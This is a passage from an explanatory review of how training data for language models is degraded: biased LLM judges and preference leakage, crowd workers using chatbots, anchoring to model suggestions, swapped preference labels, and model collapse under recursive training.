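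The 54.6% for corrupted answers is more trustworthy, because the errors were known and annotators confirmed that 92% of a sample of the corrupted answers were wrong. But no person checked the judge's choices between revisions in either setting. The annotators found the answers too long and the subjects too specialised to compare reliably.

The main experiment used only two revising models, and Google made both the larger one and the main judge. In a smaller test on about 400 corrupted answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B wrote the revisions, and the judge was right in 95.2% of the cases where only the feedback revision worked. The size of the problem evidently depends on the models. The researchers did not train a model on the revisions, so the effect of the lost corrections on a finished model is unknown.

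### Is user feedback worth training on?

Liu, Zhang and Choi did train models and were less optimistic about feedback. They used 20,000 conversations from each of two collections to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. Rewrites based on complaints gave better scores than rewrites from the question alone in three of four settings on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder. The largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8, for Mistral trained on WildChat.

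Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such disappointing results to biased judges. This is a good objection to the reward model's comparison of rewrites, but it is less convincing for the training results. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks, but the trained models were answering new questions, so GPT-4 had no earlier complaint to overlook. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a question already gives clear instructions.

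The feedback was also noisy. In conversations where the researchers had labelled every user message, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Some users praised a chatbot for harmful answers that it should have refused to give. The study also didn't remove complaints that reflected one person's taste. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions being vegan, a judge that sees the original question is right not to require a vegan recipe. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because one tested filtered complaints about specific faults and the other complaints of every kind.

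*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids using a judge to choose between answers. It started from real conversations in which about 12% of users seemed dissatisfied and only 5% satisfied. Each answer that a user had disliked became the rejected half of a preference pair, and a new answer from the model being trained automatically became the preferred half. After each round of DPO, the improved model wrote new preferred answers for the next. On WildBench, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.7 to 51.7 and that of a 14-billion-parameter one from 55.1 to 58.3.

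This method keeps the user's rejection but may lose the content of the correction. No step checks that the new answer resolves the complaint, so a different wrong refund time could become the preferred answer. The method worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint, which suggests that it makes little use of what users asked for. It also gave similar gains on UltraFeedback, where no user had complained, so the improvement may come mostly from the training procedure. Even in the real conversations, a GPT-4-based method inferred which users were dissatisfied, and LLM judges scored the final models.

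### Judges that favour related models

A judge's connection to the model that wrote the training data can also bias its scores. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common case in which one model generates the data, a second "student" model trains on it, and the first model or a closely related one judges the student. The judge scores the student too highly because the student has picked up habits of style and format that the judge favours, a bias the paper calls preference leakage.

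Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They compared two students at a time, using the students' two teachers as judges. To calculate each student's leakage score, they took the win rate its own teacher gave it, subtracted the average of the win rates it received from both judges, and divided the result by that average. The final score is the mean for the two students. If each student won 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other teacher, the final score would be 24%.

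With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen 2.5 14B students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. All the large scores came from pairs that include Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on which models a developer combines.

Further tests with GPT-4o and Gemini showed what affects the score:

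| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the same model as the generator | 23.6% |
| Generator was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the generator | 8.9% |
| Judge is a more distant relative | 2.8% |
| Student learned from the judge's preferences through DPO | 5.2% |

Mixing in human-written examples lowered the score roughly in proportion to their share of the training data, but even a small share of synthetic data caused some leakage. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the preference seems to be largely for style.

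Preference leakage cannot explain why the judge rejected corrected revisions in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, because the same model wrote both versions. Leakage is a greater risk when a person wrote one version and a model related to the judge wrote the other. Li and colleagues did not test that comparison.

Later tests give mixed results. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. A family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, and controlling for human ratings of quality did not remove the difference. Much of the difference was associated with how predictable the judge found the text. The experiment involved no training on a judge's output, so it shows a preference for related models in general. Swapping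 the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, so a pipeline that shows each pair only once may record an effect of order as a preference.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether judges favour the source of the training data. They trained two small models on dental hygiene coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, then had five judges score the models' answers. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The judges scored each answer separately instead of choosing between two, which may have given style less influence. But the test covered one subject with 200 scenarios, and no dental expert graded the answers, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

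Developers who choose a judge by its benchmark score need to know which model generated the benchmark's test data. When *RankJudge* used Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 to generate its test conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh among the judges and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

Human labels can expose such favouritism and partly correct it. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model than it wrongly favoured the opponent. The gap was 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it, but a simple statistical correction, which adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3 points.

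## Can labels collected from people still be taken as human?

Human labels can correct a biased judge only if people chose those labels themselves. A dataset may list a label as human because a person submitted it, but that person may have asked a model for the answer or approved a model's suggestion. The pipeline may also have changed a label that a person did choose, without anyone noticing.

### Workers who ask a model

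Crowd workers do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues hired 44 of them to summarise extracts from medical research papers. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's writing and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text. They estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a single task that is easy to give to a chatbot.

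*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had run studies in which crowd workers wrote free text, and 44 of the 100 had seen answers they believed a model had written. That 44% is the share of researchers who noticed the problem at least once, not the share of answers written by models, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed it. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%, perhaps because they were better at spotting such answers or had run more studies.

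The 44 researchers relied mostly on weak clues. The most common were writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Only nine had been told by workers that they used a model. When researchers suspected a model, 25 excluded the answers and 12 kept them with a warning label, but six (13.6%) included them without special treatment despite their suspicion. Nine of the 155 survey respondents also admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

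The survey covered written answers, but preferences are harder to check. A click on answer A looks the same whether the worker read both answers or pasted them into a chatbot. If workers don't have to give a written reason, the time they took may be the only clue.

Companies that build language models have this problem with their own contractors. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one said this happened all the time. According to an internal document, contractors who review others' work should not use AI detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work.

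HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays accounts from other paid trainers whom New Scientist interviewed in 2026. A worker called Alice said avoiding detection was easy because she could tell the chatbot to leave out its usual habits of style. Another, Carol, first had a model check her work against the guidelines because she feared losing her income over a mistake. She later used one model to write scenarios and another to create the accompanying files. These are anonymous accounts from a few people, so they cannot show how much training data is affected.

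Even a minority of such workers can matter, because their mistakes are no longer independent. Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two answers correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, and all three agree 52% of the time. Now suppose two of them use the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and gives both the same answer. Those two votes always form the majority, so the accuracy of the majority vote falls to 80%, but unanimous agreement rises to 68%. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the labels had improved.

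A label can also be worthless even when a person chose it without using a model. Cox interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

### Workers who approve a suggestion

Many annotation tools openly show workers a model's answer and ask them to accept or change it. Seeing that answer first may pull a worker's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

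The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Workers marked which of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", applied to each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them gave it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and also with conversations from Boston.

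GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on workers' labels. Of the labels GPT-4 proposed, 40% were also given by a majority of workers who had not seen them. That share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, when workers saw the suggestions. The share given by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels. Workers still accepted the suggestions when told they came from AI.

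The suggestions also did not save time. Workers without help averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with help took 66 to 91 seconds. The assisted groups had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions, which may account for the difference. They also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers.

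This matters especially when developers use the approved labels to test the model that suggested them. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. For a single label it is:

F1 = 2 × (excerpts given the label by both) / (excerpts given it by the model + excerpts given it by people)

Suppose a model gives a label to 20 excerpts, and people working alone give it to 10, six of which the model also labeled. The F1 score is 12/30, or 0.40. If other people instead review the model's suggestions, accept 16 of the 20 and add two of their own, the score is 32/38, or 0.84. The model's output is the same in both cases, but it appears to agree more with people in the second because 16 of the reviewers' 18 labels came from the model.

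Schroeder and colleagues found increases of this kind for most labels:

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unassisted workers | GPT-4's F1 against workers who saw its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
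| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The largest rise was 0.56, for health education and support. The score for the post-pandemic future label did not change, but GPT-4 and the unassisted workers had already agreed closely on it. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw Llama's own suggestions. The two models also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted workers. Labels anchored to one model would probably inflate other models' scores too, so testing a different model would not fully solve the problem.

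Conclusions drawn from the labels can also change. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19. A health department using the second set of labels would think this motive was much more common in the community.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. The researchers compared the labels with those of an unassisted crowd, not with an expert's answer key, so some of the rise could reflect real improvement. But a developer can't tell how much from the high F1 score, because copying the suggestions also raises it. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but this experiment did not test that.

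### Choices that change after the click

Even a worker who used no model may not notice when the system records the wrong choice. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

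Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would report that their preference labels had been swapped. Fifty people on Prolific read pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better one of each pair and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One person chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

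The swaps were hard to spot because the second page showed only one answer, without its original position or letter. Many participants may not have had strong preferences, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some may have noticed a swap and said nothing. The result therefore doesn't prove that the first clicks were meaningless, but it suggests that asking annotators to confirm or explain a stored choice is a poor way to check it, because their written reasons may defend an answer they didn't choose.

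Wu made these swaps deliberately, and no model was involved. In a real pipeline, a programming error could reverse a choice, or a model could rewrite the preferred answer after the annotator had approved it. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, whose scores came from GPT-4. The bug went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples.

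Models do not reliably catch such swaps either. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But the models still had their reasons for the first choice in context. When DeepSeek-R1 had recorded only its choice, without reasons, it accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

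### How altered labels affect a reward model

Wu tested what altered labels do in training by randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels in the HH-RLHF preference dataset and training reward models on each version. Wu then measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher, and the reward margin, which is the average difference between the two scores.

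The margin fell much sooner than accuracy. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, halving the margin required reversing 32.6%. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. Its accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed, and reached chance only at 50%.

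The reward-model formula explains why. If people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the ideal score difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, A wins only 66% of the time, and the ideal difference falls to about 0.66. The difference shrinks by 70%, but A still has the higher score, so the pair still counts as correct when measuring accuracy.

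Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt, then scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this selection improved the answers. With half the labels reversed, it was no better than picking at random, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better. Yet the reward model trained on those labels still gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think that selection was working. No people judged the final answers, so the test measures agreement with the original reward model rather than with human preferences.

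It is not safe to assume that training can tolerate bad labels up to these percentages. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Fifteen models accepted false statements about their choices more often when their first preference had been weak. If people do the same, unnoticed changes to their labels would mostly affect the pairs where such changes do the most damage. Labels copied from a chatbot are not random errors either, and may skew many pairs in the same direction.

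### Which countermeasures have been tested?

Researchers who use crowd workers mostly try to make copying harder. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had seen model use, 31 had taken precautions, including warnings (21 researchers), attention checks (19), disabling copy and paste (10) and CAPTCHAs (6). All 31 saw model-written answers anyway, but the survey put these questions only to people who had seen the problem, so this is little evidence of how well the precautions work. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Veselovsky's group, which found that such measures can reduce model use but do not eliminate it.

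A worker can understand the task, pass the attention checks and still accept most of a model's suggestions. In the anchoring experiment, workers failed 11.6% of the questions designed to test basic understanding, with no significant difference between the assisted and unassisted groups. A worker who pastes the whole task into a chatbot may also pass the checks.

Contracts can forbid model use, but companies have to enforce the ban. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The dismissals show that Mercor acts on the rule, but not how many people obey it. One trainer in New Scientist's report was assigned to catch colleagues using models by checking screenshots taken at random moments. He found chatbots open in other tabs and folders with incriminating names. A worker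 who used a second device would leave no such traces. Strict punishment may also discourage workers from admitting that they used a model, and an admission is better evidence than writing style.

Better pay may address the cause more directly. Alice told New Scientist that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that some British job advertisements from Outlier, a training platform, offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. A worker interviewed in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under such a rule, workers who read carefully risk losing pay, which gives them a reason to use a chatbot.

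Higher pay does not guarantee that workers will avoid using a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, some contractors who review ChatGPT conversations reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, although Cox does not link the dismissals to that project. Workers' accounts explain their motives but do not measure the effect of pay. A proper test would offer different rates and time limits for the same task and compare how often workers used a model.

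Some research teams have moved annotation in-house or replaced crowd workers with experts. A manager who knows the annotators can train them, give them enough time and ask how they reached a decision. The survey reports that researchers do this but gives no measurement of whether it helps. These changes may also do little to reduce anchoring, since an employee who sees a suggestion first can still be drawn to it.

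The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have workers record a label before they see any suggestion. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues partly supports this, because workers who saw no suggestions gave labels much further from GPT-4's than those of workers who did. But the researchers did not test having workers label alone, see the suggestion and then revise if they wished. They did test telling workers that the suggestions came from AI, which gave no useful protection.

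Velutharambath and colleagues used a similar order in their own analysis. Two of them independently listed themes in the free-text survey answers, and a Qwen model did the same task separately. They combined their own lists into 26 themes before checking the model's list for others, and accepted two more from it. They could therefore use the model's suggestions and still know which themes people had found first. This takes longer than approving a model's list, so it loses some of the savings that lead developers to use a model. Collecting a person's label before showing them the model's also doesn't stop someone working at home from asking a chatbot first.

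To guard against altered choices, Wu proposes asking annotators how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent across several pairs, or having them state their criteria before choosing. The paper does not test these proposals. A simpler safeguard is to have the software save the original click and the exact text of both answers, then compare this record with the final dataset. This would catch a reversed label or a rewritten answer without relying on anyone's memory.

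### When assisted labelling is acceptable

Model assistance is easiest to justify when a reviewer can check the answer against something other than the model. Velutharambath and colleagues consider model use less worrying in factual tasks, information lookup, and studies that openly examine people working with AI. In the refund case, a model could suggest "14 days" and highlight the relevant line in the shop's policy. A reviewer who reads that line can confirm the number without having to search for it. If the reviewer sees only the number, approving it adds little, because "about a week" would look just as believable.

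Model suggestions can also help find mistakes in human labels. Nahum and colleagues used models to flag examples worth checking, but left the conclusions to the experts.

Judgements of taste, tone and offensiveness need more protection, because no policy document can settle them. If a company wants to know whether customers find an answer friendly, a customer who is shown a model's verdict and approves it may be reporting the model's view instead of their own. The same applies to most preference pairs, where the developer is paying for the annotator's own reaction. Developers should collect these labels without showing annotators a model's suggestions, and should never measure a model's agreement with people using labels that the same model suggested.

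If the developer can afford only assisted labels for most of a dataset, it can have a separate group label a random sample of the same examples without suggestions. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how much the suggestions changed them, as it did in the New York experiment. The developer can make this comparison later only if each label has a field recording whether the annotator had help, because detecting model-made labels after collection is much less reliable.

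## What happens when models train on their own outputs, generation after generation?

The losses described so far can happen in a single pass through a pipeline, but many pipelines run repeatedly. A model generates part of the training data for its successor, which then generates data for the next model, and small errors can build up over generations. Researchers call the result model collapse, but they define the term in different ways, which explains many of the contradictory claims about it.

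### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The basic mechanism does not need a language model. A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has a mean, which sets its centre, and a variance, which measures its spread. Draw n numbers from such a curve, fit a new curve to them, discard the numbers, and draw the next n from the new curve. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the drawn numbers most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, x̄:

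estimated variance = (1/n) × Σ(x − x̄)²

This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. Every round applies the same factor again, so after t rounds:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds. A few chains that keep a wide spread raise this average, and in half of all chains less than about 13% of the variance remains. Larger samples slow the loss, and with n = 1,000 about 90% of the expected variance remains after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts, because each new curve takes its centre from its sample and nothing pulls it back to the original one.

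Draws from the edges of the curve disappear first. Suppose the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value and the mean has not moved. The share of draws within one original standard deviation (the square root of the original variance) of the centre rises from 68% to 90%, while the share more than three away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Rare categories can disappear even faster. Suppose one customer question in 100 is about refunding a gift. A random sample of 100 questions has a 37% chance of containing none about gift refunds, while a topic that makes up half of all questions will almost never be missing. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample without gift refunds, it gives them a probability of zero, and they can't reappear in later samples generated from that model.

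### The founding experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought the idea to wide attention. It reported collapse in language models, an older type of image generator and mixtures of bell curves. It concluded that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the rare parts of the original data disappear.

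In the language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model OPT-125M on Wikipedia articles. Each generation then produced the dataset used to fine-tune the next. When only the first generation trained on the original articles, later models became worse at predicting real text. In a second run, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly.

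*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the language results in a 2023 version of the paper, focusing on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. Later models mostly produced text that was probable under the original model, along with some that the original would never have produced. The models lost quality, but they did not keep getting worse until they were useless.

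### Replacement and accumulation

In the bell-curve example, each round discards the earlier data, which is called replacement. Under accumulation, the developer keeps the earlier data and adds the new output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by training chains of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, and a new model was trained from scratch on either that dataset alone (replacement) or all the data so far (accumulation).

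Error on test stories rose from round to round when new synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. By the eighth round of replacement, the largest model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". Accumulation also provides more training data, so the researchers tried replacement with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping original data, but not of keeping human data in particular.

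The researchers explain the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), which can serve as one unit of error. The model then labels the next batch of examples, and the process adds new noise with the same variance to those labels.

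When each new batch replaces the earlier data, the next model fits only that batch, so its weights are the previous model's weights plus the full effect of the fresh noise. Each round adds one unit of error, so after n rounds the error is n units.

Under accumulation, the fit averages over all the batches. The average of the earlier batches gives the current model's weights, and the new batch gives the same weights plus noise. In round i, the new batch is 1/i of the pool, so only 1/i of the noise effect enters the new weights. The error depends on the square of this effect, so the round adds 1/i² units. The total is

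1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

If the developer discards old data but generates i times as much new data in round i, each round adds about 1/i units. That sum grows slowly but has no upper limit:

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
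| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The middle column would also have a limit if data were generated slightly faster. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that growth a little faster than i is enough when the direction of the errors is random. If the fitting method is strongly biased, so that errors go in the same direction each time, the dataset may have to grow faster than i².

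### Does keeping the original data always work?

Dohmatob and colleagues are much more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. They write, in a passage quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They argue that even a tiny synthetic share can stop larger datasets from improving a model.

Suppose we estimate an average from a dataset in which 1% of the examples come from a model whose own average is wrong by one standard deviation. More data reduces the random error, but the estimate will still be wrong by a hundredth of a standard deviation. A million examples from this mixture therefore estimate the average about as accurately as 9,900 clean ones.

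This is compatible with the regression result. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.63 units, even though the pool is 100 times its original size. With 100 batches of real data, the error would have been about 0.01 units. Accumulation kept the damage small, but the 99 synthetic batches contributed nothing useful.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, found a more serious limit. They proved that maximum likelihood with accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the real share falls towards zero, but the proof needs assumptions similar to those statisticians have long used to show that maximum likelihood approaches the right answer as data grows. Without some of these assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even with all the original data still in the training set. The counterexamples are mathematical constructions and give little indication of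 how likely this is in a language model, but they rule out any general guarantee that keeping the original data prevents collapse.

In another theoretical result, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. This does not contradict the results with a vanishing human share, because exceeding a threshold can be sufficient for stability without being necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about an earlier result of the same kind.

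All these studies follow a single chain of models, but developers often train on the output of several models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from each data source to each model that learns from it. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a model that learns from both that self-trained model and a reliable source. Developers who buy synthetic data would therefore need to know how the supplier's model gets human data, as well as how much human data they have themselves.

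### One real data point per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) found that a single real data point in each round can prevent collapse. The result applies to exponential families, a group of simple probability distributions that includes bell curves and coin flips. *Physical Review Letters* published a later version of the paper, with Di Sarra as a fourth author, in May 2026.

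For example, a model might estimate that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, generate many flips, and re-estimate the rate from them. The new estimate is 60% on average, but in any one round it will be somewhat higher or lower, and the next round starts from that new estimate. Eventually a sample contains only heads or only tails, and the model can never produce the other side again. The probability of ending with only heads is 60%, the same as the starting estimate, so a slight bias toward heads will probably become a complete one.

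If each round also includes a new flip of the real coin, the missing side can return. The researchers derived how often the model will be in each possible state θ after many rounds. For maximum likelihood with m real data points per round:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−2m × D)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the real distribution. When the model's own sample is large, its size does not appear in the formula, so one real flip prevents collapse even among a billion generated ones.

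Preventing collapse in this sense does not make the model accurate. For a fair coin and one real flip per round, the formula implies that the model's estimate of the heads rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100% in the long run. The model can still produce both sides, but its estimate is useless. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate would typically be within about 3.5 percentage points of the truth, and generating more flips with the model would not improve it.

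The proof adds one human-made data point in every round of training. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describes the finding as adding a single such point to an AI's training data, which could suggest that one point is enough permanently. Roudi told Live Science that the next step is to test larger and more complex models. The preprint also acknowledges that large neural networks operate in a very different regime, because they have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

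### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output, which may lose nearly all its variety, lose rare cases, merge or drop whole groups of cases, or include things that could not occur in the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

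Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. In one experiment on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Three of the definitions give different verdicts on the results above:

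| Result | Error grows without limit | Any extra error | Rare cases or details vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with replacement | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Regression with accumulation | No | Yes | Not measured |
| OPT-125M trained on its own text | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Coin with one real flip per round | No | Yes | No |

Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. By that standard, regression with accumulation collapses, since its error after 100 rounds is about 160 times what it would be with 100 batches of real data.

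Even for a bell curve, whether the expected error has a limit depends on how the variance is estimated. Schaeffer and colleagues analyse a version that divides by n − 1 instead of n to correct the bias in the variance. The expected distance from the original curve then grows without limit, because the mean keeps drifting. With division by n, the shrinking variance also makes the mean's later steps smaller, and its expected squared drift never exceeds the original variance. In both versions, typical chains become narrower and lose their rare cases.

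*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) states both that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that mixing real and synthetic data is safe when the synthetic share stays below certain limits. These statements are hard to reconcile without a single definition of collapse. Differences in definition account for most of the apparent conflict between Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues, and the single-data-point result, but they do not explain away Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, in which models fail quickly despite keeping the original data.

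### Editing human text instead of replacing it

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing human text one token at a time. A language model, in this case Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, calculates how probable each token is given the ones before it. If the probability is at least 99%, the method draws a new token from the model's eight most probable candidates. It leaves all other tokens unchanged.

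This method protects the surprising parts of a text, which often only a person could have supplied. In "Refunds take 14 days", a model that has never seen the shop's policy would probably give "14" a low probability, so the method would keep the number but might redraw a predictable word such as "days".

Token editing changes very little text, however. A token with a 99% probability will usually come out the same when redrawn. In the biomedical text the researchers analysed, 27% of tokens had a probability of at least 90%, and fewer would have passed the 99% threshold. If the method samples at the model's ordinary probabilities, it changes fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000. This helps to explain why the text keeps its variety, but it also means that developers cannot use token editing for most of the tasks they generate data for, such as adopting a friendlier tone or writing a new answer.

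The edits still helped somewhat in training. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 38.8 on five tests after further training on the original biomedical text, and 40.9 after further training on the edited text. For Llama 3, the averages were 56.0 and 56.5. These experiments used one round of editing, so they do not show what happens over many generations.

For repeated editing, Zhu and colleagues rely on a proof that the error in linear regression is never more than twice that of the first model, however many rounds follow. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof requires the number of edits to shrink by a fixed proportion each round, while the measured number fell only slightly. The published version states this condition only for a second, more detailed bound. But the first bound must also require some limit on editing, because changing every label in every round would be the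 same as replacement, whose error grows without limit.

### How much difference does the real share make?

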